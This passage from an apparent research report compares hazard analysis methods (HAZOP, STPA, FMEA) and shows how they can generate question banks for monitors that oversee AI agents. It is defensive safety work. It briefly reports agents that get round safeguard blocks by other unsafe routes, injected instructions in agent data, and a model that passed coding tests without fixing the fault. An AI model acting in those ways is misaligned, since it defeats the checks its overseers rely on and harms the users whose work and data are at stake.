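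Leveson and Thomas give a procedure for finding those actions. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, make a controller responsible for it, and ask which commands the controller needs to meet that responsibility. Here, the hazard is that needed data has no recoverable copy, so the agent must be able to make one. The analysts would identify the backup as a necessary action even if the company had no rule about backups.

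The same reasoning helps catch actions on the wrong target. A HAZOP monitor catches these only if it infers the right intent, but STPA leads to them directly from the hazard that people cannot access data they need.

STPA still depends on analysts identifying the right losses and hazards in advance, just as HAZOP depends on them correctly stating the intent of each step. A list of losses is short and general, so it is probably easier to get right. But if the analysts never think of privacy as a loss, they won't ask about an agent that opens a shared folder of salary records.

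In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked through an example of a missing action, using a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. They first asked what each of the people affected, including meeting attendees, values. Attendees value timely notice, so late notice is a loss. From this they derived a requirement that the agent promptly tell attendees about every change, and then an exact rule that the agent must send one email to every attendee after each update to an event.

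The rule makes an omission much easier to detect, because the monitor can find the update in the record and then check for the particular emails that should follow it. Similarly, when the monitor finds a deletion, it can check for an earlier backup. Like the fact lists in Fox and colleagues' clinical tests, these specific checks may suit language models better than a general instruction to look for gaps, but no one has shown that the result carries over to agent trajectories.

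### Complete relative to the structure

The four types cover every control action in the structure, but a controller or channel that the analysts left out generates no questions. The disk-space structure doesn't include the nightly invoice program or the person who runs it. A monitor could answer all 14 questions correctly without considering whether the agent should have warned that person. If the analysts add the person, with a "notify" action from the agent, they get four more slots, including one for an agent that deletes the data without warning the person.

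Omissions like this are hard to avoid. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) names limited imagination as one reason organisations underestimate risk, and notes that a system may be able to do more than people assume. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) accepts that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. It argues that the method opens these judgements to inspection but doesn't remove them.

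Leveson and Thomas say that analysts can begin with an incomplete structure because the later stages help to reveal missing feedback and controls. In the disk-space task, an analyst might ask what feedback the agent needs in order to know that nobody uses a dataset. The date the dataset was last read shows that someone read it, but not who. Trying to find out who read it could lead the analyst to the invoice program. This works when the gap is in a loop that the analysts have already drawn. It seems less likely to reveal a controller that nobody thought of, such as a second agent that cleans the same disk.

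The problem is worse for general-purpose agents. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a wide scope. Analysts can easily list three tools, but an agent with a command line can run almost any program, so they would have to group its commands by effect, such as deleting data, sending it elsewhere or changing who has access. If they left out an effect, their questions would not cover it.

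### STPA and HAZOP compared

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) used STPA alongside SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to study a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. SHARD's five guidewords are omission, commission, early, late and value. Omission corresponds to "not providing" in STPA, commission to "providing", and early and late to wrong timing. Many of the hazards the researchers found came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than from broken components.

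The larger differences are in what the analysts start from and what they apply the questions to:

| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A list of steps or parts, with the intent of each | Losses, hazards and a control structure |
| What it makes visible | Any departure from the intent, harmful or not | Missing, wrong or mistimed commands, poor feedback, and harm from parts that work as designed |
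| What it tends to miss | Harm that the intended behaviour causes | Harm involving controllers or channels outside the structure |
| Main labour | Choosing and discussing many pairs | Building the structure, then finding contexts and causes |

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA and HAZOP directly. Three researchers applied STPA and two others applied HAZOP to driverless vehicles that carry shipping containers among trucks and pedestrians. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, because many of the dangers concerned the timing or order of commands. The researchers still saw a difference in principle, because STPA can reveal designs that are themselves dangerous, while HAZOP looks only for deviations from the design. STPA also requires analysts to state the context in which each action is unsafe and to consider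 whether feedback confirms that a command took effect, which a HAZOP team may overlook.

This evidence is modest because it covers only one system, the teams exchanged some ideas at the start, and the comparison rests on the participants' experience, not on counts of hazards. Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more. However, they are promoting their own method, and they cite workshop presentations as support.

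Sources also disagree about how much work STPA requires. Leveson and Thomas say it takes much less time than older methods, but Heikkilä and colleagues' two teams took about equally long, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes HAZOP as easier to carry out and explain.

For a monitor, the balance may depend on how often the analysis can be reused. A company could draw one control structure for all the clean-up jobs on its servers, while a HAZOP monitor needs an intent for the steps of each new trajectory. Control-action analysis could also raise fewer false alarms. With one question per slot and the 1% chance of a mistaken flag per question assumed earlier, the 14 filled slots would raise a false alarm on about 13% of harmless trajectories, compared with 19% for the 21 questions on the shortened HAZOP list. The advantage shrinks if a slot needs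 several questions or if the agent deletes many folders, since the monitor has to check each deletion separately.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Doshi and colleagues come closest to a monitor for agents. They tested their rules in a formal model of the calendar agent, a mathematical description that software can search for violations. The software quickly found sequences in which private information ended up in an email when the rules were absent, but found no violations in any sequence up to a set length when they were present. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. This shows that such rules can work in a model, given accurate labels for private data. The test did not involve a real agent or compare STPA with another way of finding the hazards.

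Other researchers have applied STPA to the wider system around an agent. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside an imagined AI company based on public documents. The three controllers in their control structure are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. In one of the unsafe control actions they found, the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for an internal decision, or it may have received the warning late. On this view, a monitor is also part of the control structure, and a correct flag can be useless if it arrives late.

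Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, STECA, to look for gaps in the companies' published safety frameworks. They found a named controller with authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but none with authority to cut it back. A reader who checked only the powers the frameworks assign could easily miss this omission. The researchers call their results exploratory and have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice.

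Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of an AI system. They expect actions with the wrong timing or duration to be especially hard to manage, because AI systems can act much faster than the people who control them. They demonstrated their framework on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They did not compare it with frameworks built on other methods, and they say they know of no technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

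Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. This is the claim most relevant to monitors, but the study demonstrates STPA without measuring it against other methods, as do those by Carlucci, Barrett and their colleagues. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that fills in hazard analyses.

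## Turning a hazard analysis into a running monitor

For the disk-space task, STPA produced 14 questions and the shortened HAZOP produced 21. A monitor can get such questions in two ways. People can do the analysis once, before the agent is deployed, and give the monitor a finished set of questions and rules. Or the monitor can do the analysis itself, identifying the hazards and writing new questions for every trajectory.

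### Once before deployment, or on every trajectory

An analysis before deployment takes skilled labour, but the company can spread that labour over many jobs. If five people spend a day analysing clean-up jobs and the agent then does 10,000 of them, the analysis takes about 14 seconds of labour per job. A monitor that repeats the analysis for every job needs none of that labour, but it uses computing power to write out the hazards and questions each time before answering the questions.

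Repeating the analysis helps a monitor adapt to new tasks. If the company later lets the agent send email, none of the 14 questions covers whether data left the company. A monitor that repeats the analysis would find the email in the trajectory and could write a question about it.

The finished bank is easier to check. An engineer can read 14 questions in a few minutes and try them on old trajectories. When a monitor writes its own questions, a reviewer who sees only the flags never learns that a question was missing. The questions may also change from run to run, and text in the trajectory may influence them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* identified similar hazards in its AI tool for hazard analysis. The tool's governing principles could change between runs, and a tampered system description could steer the result.

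Language models make many mistakes when they turn written policies into rules, so somebody needs to check the results. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the policies of two simulated customer-service desks. Their software had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. Simple checks against the list of tools caught such faults without another model.

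Other faults show up only in use. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded runs and found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. That rule was in a domain they used for development. A company could test a bank of questions the same way, by running it over harmless trajectories and counting the flags.

People could also combine the two approaches by defining the losses, hazards and control structure themselves and leaving the monitor to fill in the context, such as which data somebody needs on a given server. This would keep the part that most needs checking short and stable.

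### One hazard in three forms

One hazard is that data somebody needs has no recoverable copy. An analyst can turn it into a fixed rule that ordinary software applies to the tool call, or into a question for a language model, either narrow or open-ended.

| Form | Check | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Block a delete command unless a backup of the same path has already succeeded | The presence, order and exact contents of tool calls |
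| Narrow question | Before this deletion, had the agent finished a backup of that data, or does the trajectory show another copy? | Known hazards that take some interpretation to recognise |
| Open question | Could this step leave anyone without data they need? | Hazards that nobody described in advance |

Fixed rules are fast and give the same result every time. The rules in *NOMOS* take microseconds to apply, while a language model checking the same kind of policy lengthened the simulations by 74% on average. With the rules in place, the share of the airline agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The agent also made fewer state-changing calls overall, 116 instead of 353, but completed at least as many tasks.

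Doshi and colleagues sort their rules into four kinds: those that forbid an action, require one, allow one without asking the user, or make the agent ask first. The backup rule could require a backup instead of just refusing the deletion.

A rule describes a command, but the hazard is an effect that other commands can also cause. For example, a rule about delete commands wouldn't apply if an agent with a command line destroyed a dataset by overwriting it with an empty file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) describes a study in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly, because they got around the blocks in other unsafe ways. This was a single study of agents that carry out transactions, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

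Rules that match specific words are even more brittle. Dubois and colleagues searched trajectories for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed clear refusals that used none of them. They switched to having a language model read the whole trajectory.

A rule can also block harmless work. The backup rule would stop a deletion even on a server that copies its disk every hour. Yu and colleagues had this problem with a rule that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. In their banking tests, the rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

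Somebody still has to think of a hazard before writing a narrow question about it. *TRACE* (2026) reports a case in which a user asked an agent to speed up an assembly line, and the agent looked up the settings and raised the speed. A monitor trained on agent trajectories passed this because every call was legitimate and nothing looked like an attack. A rule could cap the speed if an engineer had supplied the safe limit, and a narrow question could cover whether the agent had checked that limit. If nobody has written such a rule or question, only an open question might lead the monitor to consider the danger that faster machinery poses to people's hands.

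Open questions can miss omissions, because language models are poor at noticing them without a specific item to look for. It makes sense to combine rules for commands whose exact conditions are known, narrow questions for known hazards that need judgement, and an open question for the rest. Some tools for analysing trajectories already support a mixture. *Transect* (2026), for example, separates scanners that extract information without a model from scanners that call one.

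### What the questions cost

Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps and the monitor has 14 questions that all apply at every step. Each step adds 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and each question is 50 tokens long. A monitor that runs before a step receives the whole trajectory up to that point, which averages 25,250 tokens. This example leaves out the monitor's general instructions and the length of its answers.

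| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One call per question at every step | 1,400 | 35.4 million |
| One batched call per step, with all 14 questions | 100 | 2.6 million |
| One call for the finished trajectory | 1 | 51,000 |

Almost all of the input is the same trajectory repeated, so batching the questions cuts the input by a factor of nearly 14.

For comparison, the agent itself processes about 2.5 million tokens if it also rereads its whole history at every step. If the monitor uses a model of the same size, one batched call per step would roughly double the computing needed for input, and one call per question would multiply it by 15. Checking only the finished trajectory would add 2%, but it would come too late to save the dataset. OpenAI's overhead of about 20% falls between checking the finished trajectory and making one batched call per step.

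If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the first two totals fall to the equivalent of 3.65 million and 370,000 full-price tokens. Giving the monitor only the last ten steps would cut the batched total to about 550,000, even at full price. But when the monitor checked a deletion at step 60, its input would not include a backup made at step 20.

A better way to save tokens is to ask the questions only before steps that change something. A fixed rule can often identify these steps with very little computation. With ten such steps, evenly spaced, batched calls need about 280,000 tokens, or 11% of the agent's own input. As with the shortened HAZOP list, the drawback is that the monitor no longer checks steps that only read.

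False alarms may be a tighter limit than computing power. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a mistaken flag, as assumed earlier, a monitor that gives 1,400 answers on a harmless trajectory will almost certainly raise a false alarm, whether it uses 1,400 calls or 100. Even with ten steps and 140 answers, the chance is 76%. Reducing the chance for 1,400 answers to the 13% calculated for 14 would require an error rate of about 0.01% per answer. The real figures are probably less extreme, because a monitor that misjudges one step is likely to repeat the mistake at the next. Still, a question bank designed for one pass over a finished trajectory can't simply run at every step with the same threshold.

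### Systems that already divide the judgement

Several current systems, including the three below, split a monitor's judgement into parts. These three show what happens when a monitor works with a fixed set of checks, but none is a HAZOP or an STPA. Their categories come from known attacks and from ways that tool calls go wrong, not from applying guidewords to an intent or analysing control actions.

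In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that makes one batched call before each tool call. After a brief analysis, it judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the action is safe, controversial or unsafe. They trained it from Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, and took a third off the reward for each wrong answer.

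On one set of steps, where many attacks were instructions planted in the agent's data, Qwen2.5-7B caught 99% of the unsafe calls but flagged so many safe ones that only 44% of its verdicts were right. The trained monitor caught 89% of the unsafe calls, and 92% of its verdicts were right. Most of that difference could come from training rather than the three-part format. Mou and colleagues made a closer comparison by training one version on all three judgements and another on the safety rating alone. The three-part version raised fewer false alarms and had a better F1 score, but the extra labels may have helped simply by giving the model more to learn from.

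The separate judgements also helped the agent. Passing the monitor's output back to the agent, instead of stopping the task, reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. In one test, attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time with no monitor, 26% when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7% when it received the full output.

These judgements would help little in the disk-space case. The request is harmless and there is no attacker, so the monitor would have to rely on the third judgement, which is about as general as asking whether the step is safe.

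In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from failures instead of attacks. They tested agents on 580 scenarios involving work such as email, calendars and customer service, and sorted the failures into five types: the wrong tool, invalid or missing parameters, a missing required call, repeated calls, and the wrong order. They then built three checks: one for the arguments of a call, one for a required tool that the agent skipped, and one for irrelevant or redundant calls.

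Each check is a separate call to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Naik and colleagues describe the checks as rule-based. All three run at once before each tool step. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and up to two retries before the system blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones into failures.

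The second figure, 0.5%, may be lower than the false alarm rate as this report defines it, because a scenario counts as a success if a check wrongly objects but the agent still finishes the task after a retry. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the results, which may have favoured checks that run on the same model.

The pattern of failures gives some support to STPA's "not providing" category. Missing required calls were the most common type of failure for every agent, at 36% to 57% of the total, while calls in the wrong order never exceeded 4.4%. A monitor for such agents would gain more from asking about omitted actions than about order. But most of these failures were tasks done improperly, such as creating a calendar event without checking for conflicts, and dangerous failures may be distributed differently.

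In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a list of hazards affects a monitor. Their benchmark, TraceSafe-Bench, has 12 risk categories in four groups: planted instructions, leaks of private data, invented tools or values, and inconsistent tool descriptions. They made more than 1,000 test cases, each by inserting one fault at a known step in a successful trajectory. They tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails, though not every model in every setting.

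The table shows balanced accuracy for the best system in each setting and for two individual models. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on unsafe cases and accuracy on harmless cases. Random guessing on a yes-or-no verdict would score about 50%.

| What the monitor had to do | Best system | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say safe or unsafe, without the list | 59% | 48% | 59% |
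| Say safe or unsafe, with the list | 63% | 48% | 63% |
| Choose "harmless" or one of the 4 groups | 84% | 84% | 47% |
| Choose "harmless" or one of the 12 categories | 60% | 60% | 51% |

Supplying the list alone did little for either model. Having to choose a group cut Qwen3-14B's false alarm rate from 90% to 16% but made gpt-oss-120b worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed categories help, but this holds for only some of their models. Scores drop between 4 groups and 12 categories partly because a monitor that spots a fault but picks the wrong category gets no credit, even though in practice its flag would still bring the trajectory to a reviewer.

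The monitors were limited mostly by their ability to read structured data, such as the nested lists of names and values in a tool call. Across models, results on the benchmark correlated strongly (0.79) with performance on a task that requires reading such data, and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Monitors did well on faults that leave an obvious mark, such as an exposed password-like key. When they had to name the exact category, they often scored below 20% on subtler faults, such as a tool whose description contradicts its name. Many of the models were small, and today's strongest would probably do better. But the result suggests that some misses would be better fixed by presenting the tool calls more clearly, or by adding a fixed rule that compares them with the tool's specification, than by asking the monitor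 another question.

### Room for what the list leaves out

In TraceSafe-Bench's sorting tasks, a monitor has to call a trajectory harmless or put it in a listed category. This works in the benchmark because the researchers inserted every fault. In real use, a monitor with the same choices would have to put a new kind of hazard in the wrong category or call it harmless.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, deals with this by adding an "other" category for anything not on its list. Its reviewers are language models that look for cheating when AI agents take tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer gets this category along with a list of the known ways to cheat on a particular test, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The reviewer also gets the trajectory, the agent's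 score and the intended solution. It reads the whole trajectory once and returns a confidence from 1 to 10 for each category that applies, with a justification and the relevant message numbers.

Three different models review each trajectory, and CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5. People then confirmed the cases of successful cheating. On one set of 498 programming tasks, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the fault. CAISI warns that its reviewers may have missed other cases.

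The list grew out of broader checks. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, which flagged any internet search and any successful solution that differed from the expected one. People read the flags and wrote more precise categories. Where the three models disagreed, the team checked for an unclear rule. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, which fits the HAZOP principle that a deviation can only be defined relative to a stated intent.

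Cheating on a test is a narrower problem than danger in general, and a test usually comes with a known solution. Still, NIST (2025) suggests that this work and systems that monitor deployed AI could inform each other. A monitor built from a hazard analysis needs the open category at least as much, because its list covers only the losses, steps and controllers that the analysts thought of.

Flags in that category probably need separate handling. Suppose one of three reviewers reports a new hazard with a confidence of 9 and the other two report nothing. If a missing report counts as zero, the average is 3, and a threshold of 5 would discard the only report of a hazard that isn't on the list. A company could lower the threshold for "other", but vague flags would then add to the alerts people have to read. It could instead send a sample of the "other" flags to the people who maintain the question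 bank, without raising an alert.

In the disk-space case, such a flag might point to the nightly invoice program. Once a person had confirmed the flag, the analysts could add the program's owner to the control structure, and the next monitor could check specifically whether that owner had been warned before the agent deleted anything.

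## How complete and repeatable hazard analysis is in human hands

A monitor's question bank can only be as complete as the hazard analysis behind it. Chemical companies have long relied on HAZOP, and hospitals took up similar methods in the 1990s. A few researchers have tested how much analysts find and whether a second team would find the same things. Their studies are mostly small and usually count list entries rather than accidents prevented, but they show gaps in the analyses that are hard to dismiss.

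### Three measures

In 1985, Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested HAZOP and a second method called work safety analysis. Critics were complaining that such analyses left things out, but few people had checked. Suokas used three measures. Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, a 2006 study of a British defence project, write them as ratios and cite Suokas's results for HAZOP:

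| Measure | Ratio | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one person or team found ÷ all hazards anyone found in the experiment | From 100% down to 50% |
| Coverage | Hazards found with the method ÷ all hazards found in the experiment that the method is meant to look for | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that analysts also found with the method ÷ all hazards in accident reports | 71% |

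Suppose two engineers separately use HAZOP to analyse the disk clean-up job. One finds eight hazards and the other finds six, with four in common, so together they find ten. The first engineer's reliability is 80% and the second's is 60%. If another method then finds two more hazards that HAZOP should have caught, HAZOP's coverage is 10 out of 12, or 83%. If the company's past incidents involved five hazards and the engineers listed three of them, the validity is 60%.

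Suokas's coverage counts individual hazards, not kinds of hazard as a monitor's coverage does. Of the three measures, validity is the closest to a monitor's recall, because accidents supply hazards that the analysts did not choose. A hazard that everyone in the experiment missed has no effect on reliability or on Suokas's coverage, since it appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Validity can also miss hazards because, as Caseley and colleagues point out, some may never have caused an accident by the time a system goes out of service.

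The wide range for reliability comes partly from what Suokas counted. Agreement on the hazards themselves reached 100% in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when the count also included the deviations that lead to accidents and the permanent features of a workplace that make them likely. A monitor needs this added detail. For example, two analysts who agree that losing needed data is a hazard may not both think to ask whether there is a backup.

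Suokas attributes many of the omissions to the methods' search procedures, which are closer to heuristics than to algorithms. With an algorithm, any two analysts would produce the same list from the same drawings. HAZOP fixes the prompts but leaves the team to think of causes and consequences, so the result depends on who is on the team. More experience doesn't reliably help. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

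### Checking the lists against real incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and took 18 more from a data bank. They judged whether analysts applying the methods to the whole plant would have identified each contributing factor. The four methods were HAZOP, action error analysis, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the management oversight and risk tree. In an FMEA, a team lists how each component or step can fail and rates the effects.

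| Where the factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| Human actions | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| All factors | 0.55 |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. Suokas and Pyy expected analysts to cover management and information mainly in general terms, without identifying the specific problem behind an incident. For example, analysts might write "poor communication" on the worksheet without saying which message would fail to reach its recipient.

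These figures are the evaluators' estimates of what analysts would have found. The evaluators knew how each incident had happened, which may have made its causes look easier to foresee. The two lower figures are probably more relevant to an agent. In the disk-space case, no equipment broke, and the agent's mistake was more like a misdiagnosis.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hazard analyses with reported incidents. Two teams at hospitals in the same English trust had each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. In three years of the trust's incident reports, the researchers found 22 incidents within the scope of the analyses. Thirteen of these (59%) were of types the teams had listed. The other nine were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

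The teams understood the main steps of the process. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards drew up the same steps of prescribing, administering and monitoring. But when the teams asked how each step could fail, they thought of doses that were wrong or late and overlooked doses that were never given, although these were the most common failure in the incident reports.

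HAZOP's guideword NO, applied to giving a dose, produces that failure, a dose not given, and so does STPA's "not providing". This is a reasonable argument for fixed prompts, but Shebl and colleagues did not try them. The 22 incidents are also a small sample, and staff report only what they notice. The study's other check, a review by colleagues who had not taken part, produced even less evidence because only three of the 56 people approached replied. One of them pointed out that the teams had overlooked checks for allergies and records of the patient's weight and age.

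Expert teams also miss hazards in chemical plants. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a comparison of HAZOP and STPA on a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a seal-gas supply when a unit called the methanator tripped, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same design without knowing about the fire, and identified the fire's causes and the necessary corrections. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

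This is the most direct evidence that STPA can catch a missing command that a competent HAZOP team overlooks. But the researchers chose a plant where a HAZOP had already missed an accident, so on that accident HAZOP could at best tie with STPA, and only if the STPA team missed it too. A balanced test would include accidents at plants where the designers had relied on STPA. Leveson, who created STPA, calls the study the most scientific comparison so far and says there have been very few. She also says that many published comparisons compare expert HAZOP teams with people who are new to STPA.

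Accident investigations give a bleaker impression than any of these studies. MacGregor's *Results Matter* summarises 21 major incidents that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated between 1998 and 2008, in which 39 people died and 282 were injured. Failure to identify a credible cause during the hazard analysis contributed to more of these incidents than any other type of failure. But investigators see only the plants where something went wrong, so their findings don't show how many accidents the same kind of analysis prevented elsewhere.

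### Whether a second team finds the same hazards

The hospital teams each listed 50 possible failures in the use of the two antibiotics, but only 17 were on both lists, even though the teams had divided the process into much the same steps. If a method made analyses complete, two competent teams using it on the same system would produce nearly the same list.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two hazard analysis methods at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots (*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, 2014). One group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step. The other used HFMEA, a version of FMEA for healthcare. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the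 same diagram of the service's tasks.

The SWIFT group found 61 risks in two hours and the HFMEA group found 72 in six hours, including lunch. Two researchers then matched the lists:

| | SWIFT list | HFMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |
| Total | 61 | 72 |

Some of the unmatched risks were serious. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including the risk of recording the wrong dose, had no match at all.

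Some of the disagreement may come from how the lists were matched. When the two researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then added a category for partial matches and settled their differences by discussion. Stricter or looser matching would change the counts, though probably not enough to make these lists similar.

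In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) examined whether analysts get consistent results when they repeat an analysis. Groups of participants twice applied STPA and two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability between the two occasions and weak to moderate validity against a reference standard. None of the differences between the methods was statistically significant. The researchers used signal detection theory, which accounts for false alarms as well as hits, so a longer list of risks does not automatically score better.

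The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, reports much better agreement. It says it had pairs of equivalent expert teams analyse the same units at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy gives no counts and doesn't explain how it matched the findings, and it has a commercial interest in the method.

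Still, salesmanship probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 80% and a third. None of the participants at the warfarin service had used these methods before, and nine out of ten thought they needed more time. The consultancy's figure assumes a good leader, up-to-date drawings and people who know the plant. Few engineers have much practice at analysing AI agents this way, so a company's first attempts may well produce results like the hospital's.

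Even when two teams find the same hazard, they may disagree about how much it matters. In the defence project that Caseley and colleagues studied, two contractors had 35 hazards in common and gave 23 of them the same severity rating. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

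In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store. Teams that ranked accidents by probability could reach completely different conclusions from teams that ranked them without using probabilities. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on the order, despite big differences in their estimates.

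FMEA's usual scoring makes such disagreements worse. A team rates severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, two failures rated 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both score 192. Raising the severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second only to 216. If a company used such scores to cut questions from a monitor's list, a one-point disagreement could determine whether a question was kept.

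### Controlled comparisons between methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students in Stuttgart derive safety requirements for software. They used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group of seven students used all three techniques, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had two hours of training in each technique and two hours for each analysis.

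| Technique | Recall | Coverage of types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated recall by dividing the number of requirements found with one technique by the total from all three. The three recall figures add up to exactly 1, which would happen only if no requirement appeared on two lists or if the total counted duplicates separately. Either way, the figures show how long each list was relative to the others, not how many of the necessary requirements the students missed.

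The coverage column is more informative because it counts different types of requirement, such as those for missing inputs, wrong outputs or missing feedback. STPA is only slightly ahead of FMEA on that measure, and both are far ahead of fault trees. The STPA groups also took longer, and per minute of work, STPA's share of the requirements was only about 10% higher than FMEA's. However, the STPA groups came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have added more with extra time.

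Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems effective but slow for beginners. That conclusion is fair but limited, because each technique produced only three group reports. Differences between systems or between groups of students could easily affect averages from so few reports.

MacGregor compared the results of real HAZOPs at oil and gas facilities with those of a method called Process Flow Failure Modes. In that method, the leader works through the drawings before the meeting and lists what would happen if each component failed or an operator made a mistake. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 different causes of trouble, compared with 93 from the other method. At a gas well, the counts were 67 and 119. The heavy-oil HAZOP included no failures that affect the whole system, such as a loss of power, which suggests that a team working through one node at a time can overlook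 them. That team also listed fewer causes for the later nodes, perhaps because its members were tired or short of time.

MacGregor favours the rival method, and counting causes gives a minor one as much weight as a deadly one. The HAZOP teams also listed causes that nobody could have found in the drawings, such as maintenance problems and the physical position of equipment. For an agent's monitor, the equivalent would be for one person to work systematically through the agent's tools and permissions, then ask the people who use the server what the documents leave out.

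### Estimating what both teams missed

Counting the hazards on two lists doesn't directly show how many are missing from both. Caseley and colleagues tried to estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch some animals, tag them and release them. If half the animals in a later catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population.

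For hazards, let *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>2</sub> be the numbers that two teams find and *N*<sub>12</sub> the number that both find. If the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find, the second team should find the same fraction of the first team's hazards as of all hazards. So *N*<sub>12</sub> / *N*<sub>1</sub> = *N*<sub>2</sub> / *N*, which gives:

*N* = *N*<sub>1</sub> × *N*<sub>2</sub> / *N*<sub>12</sub>

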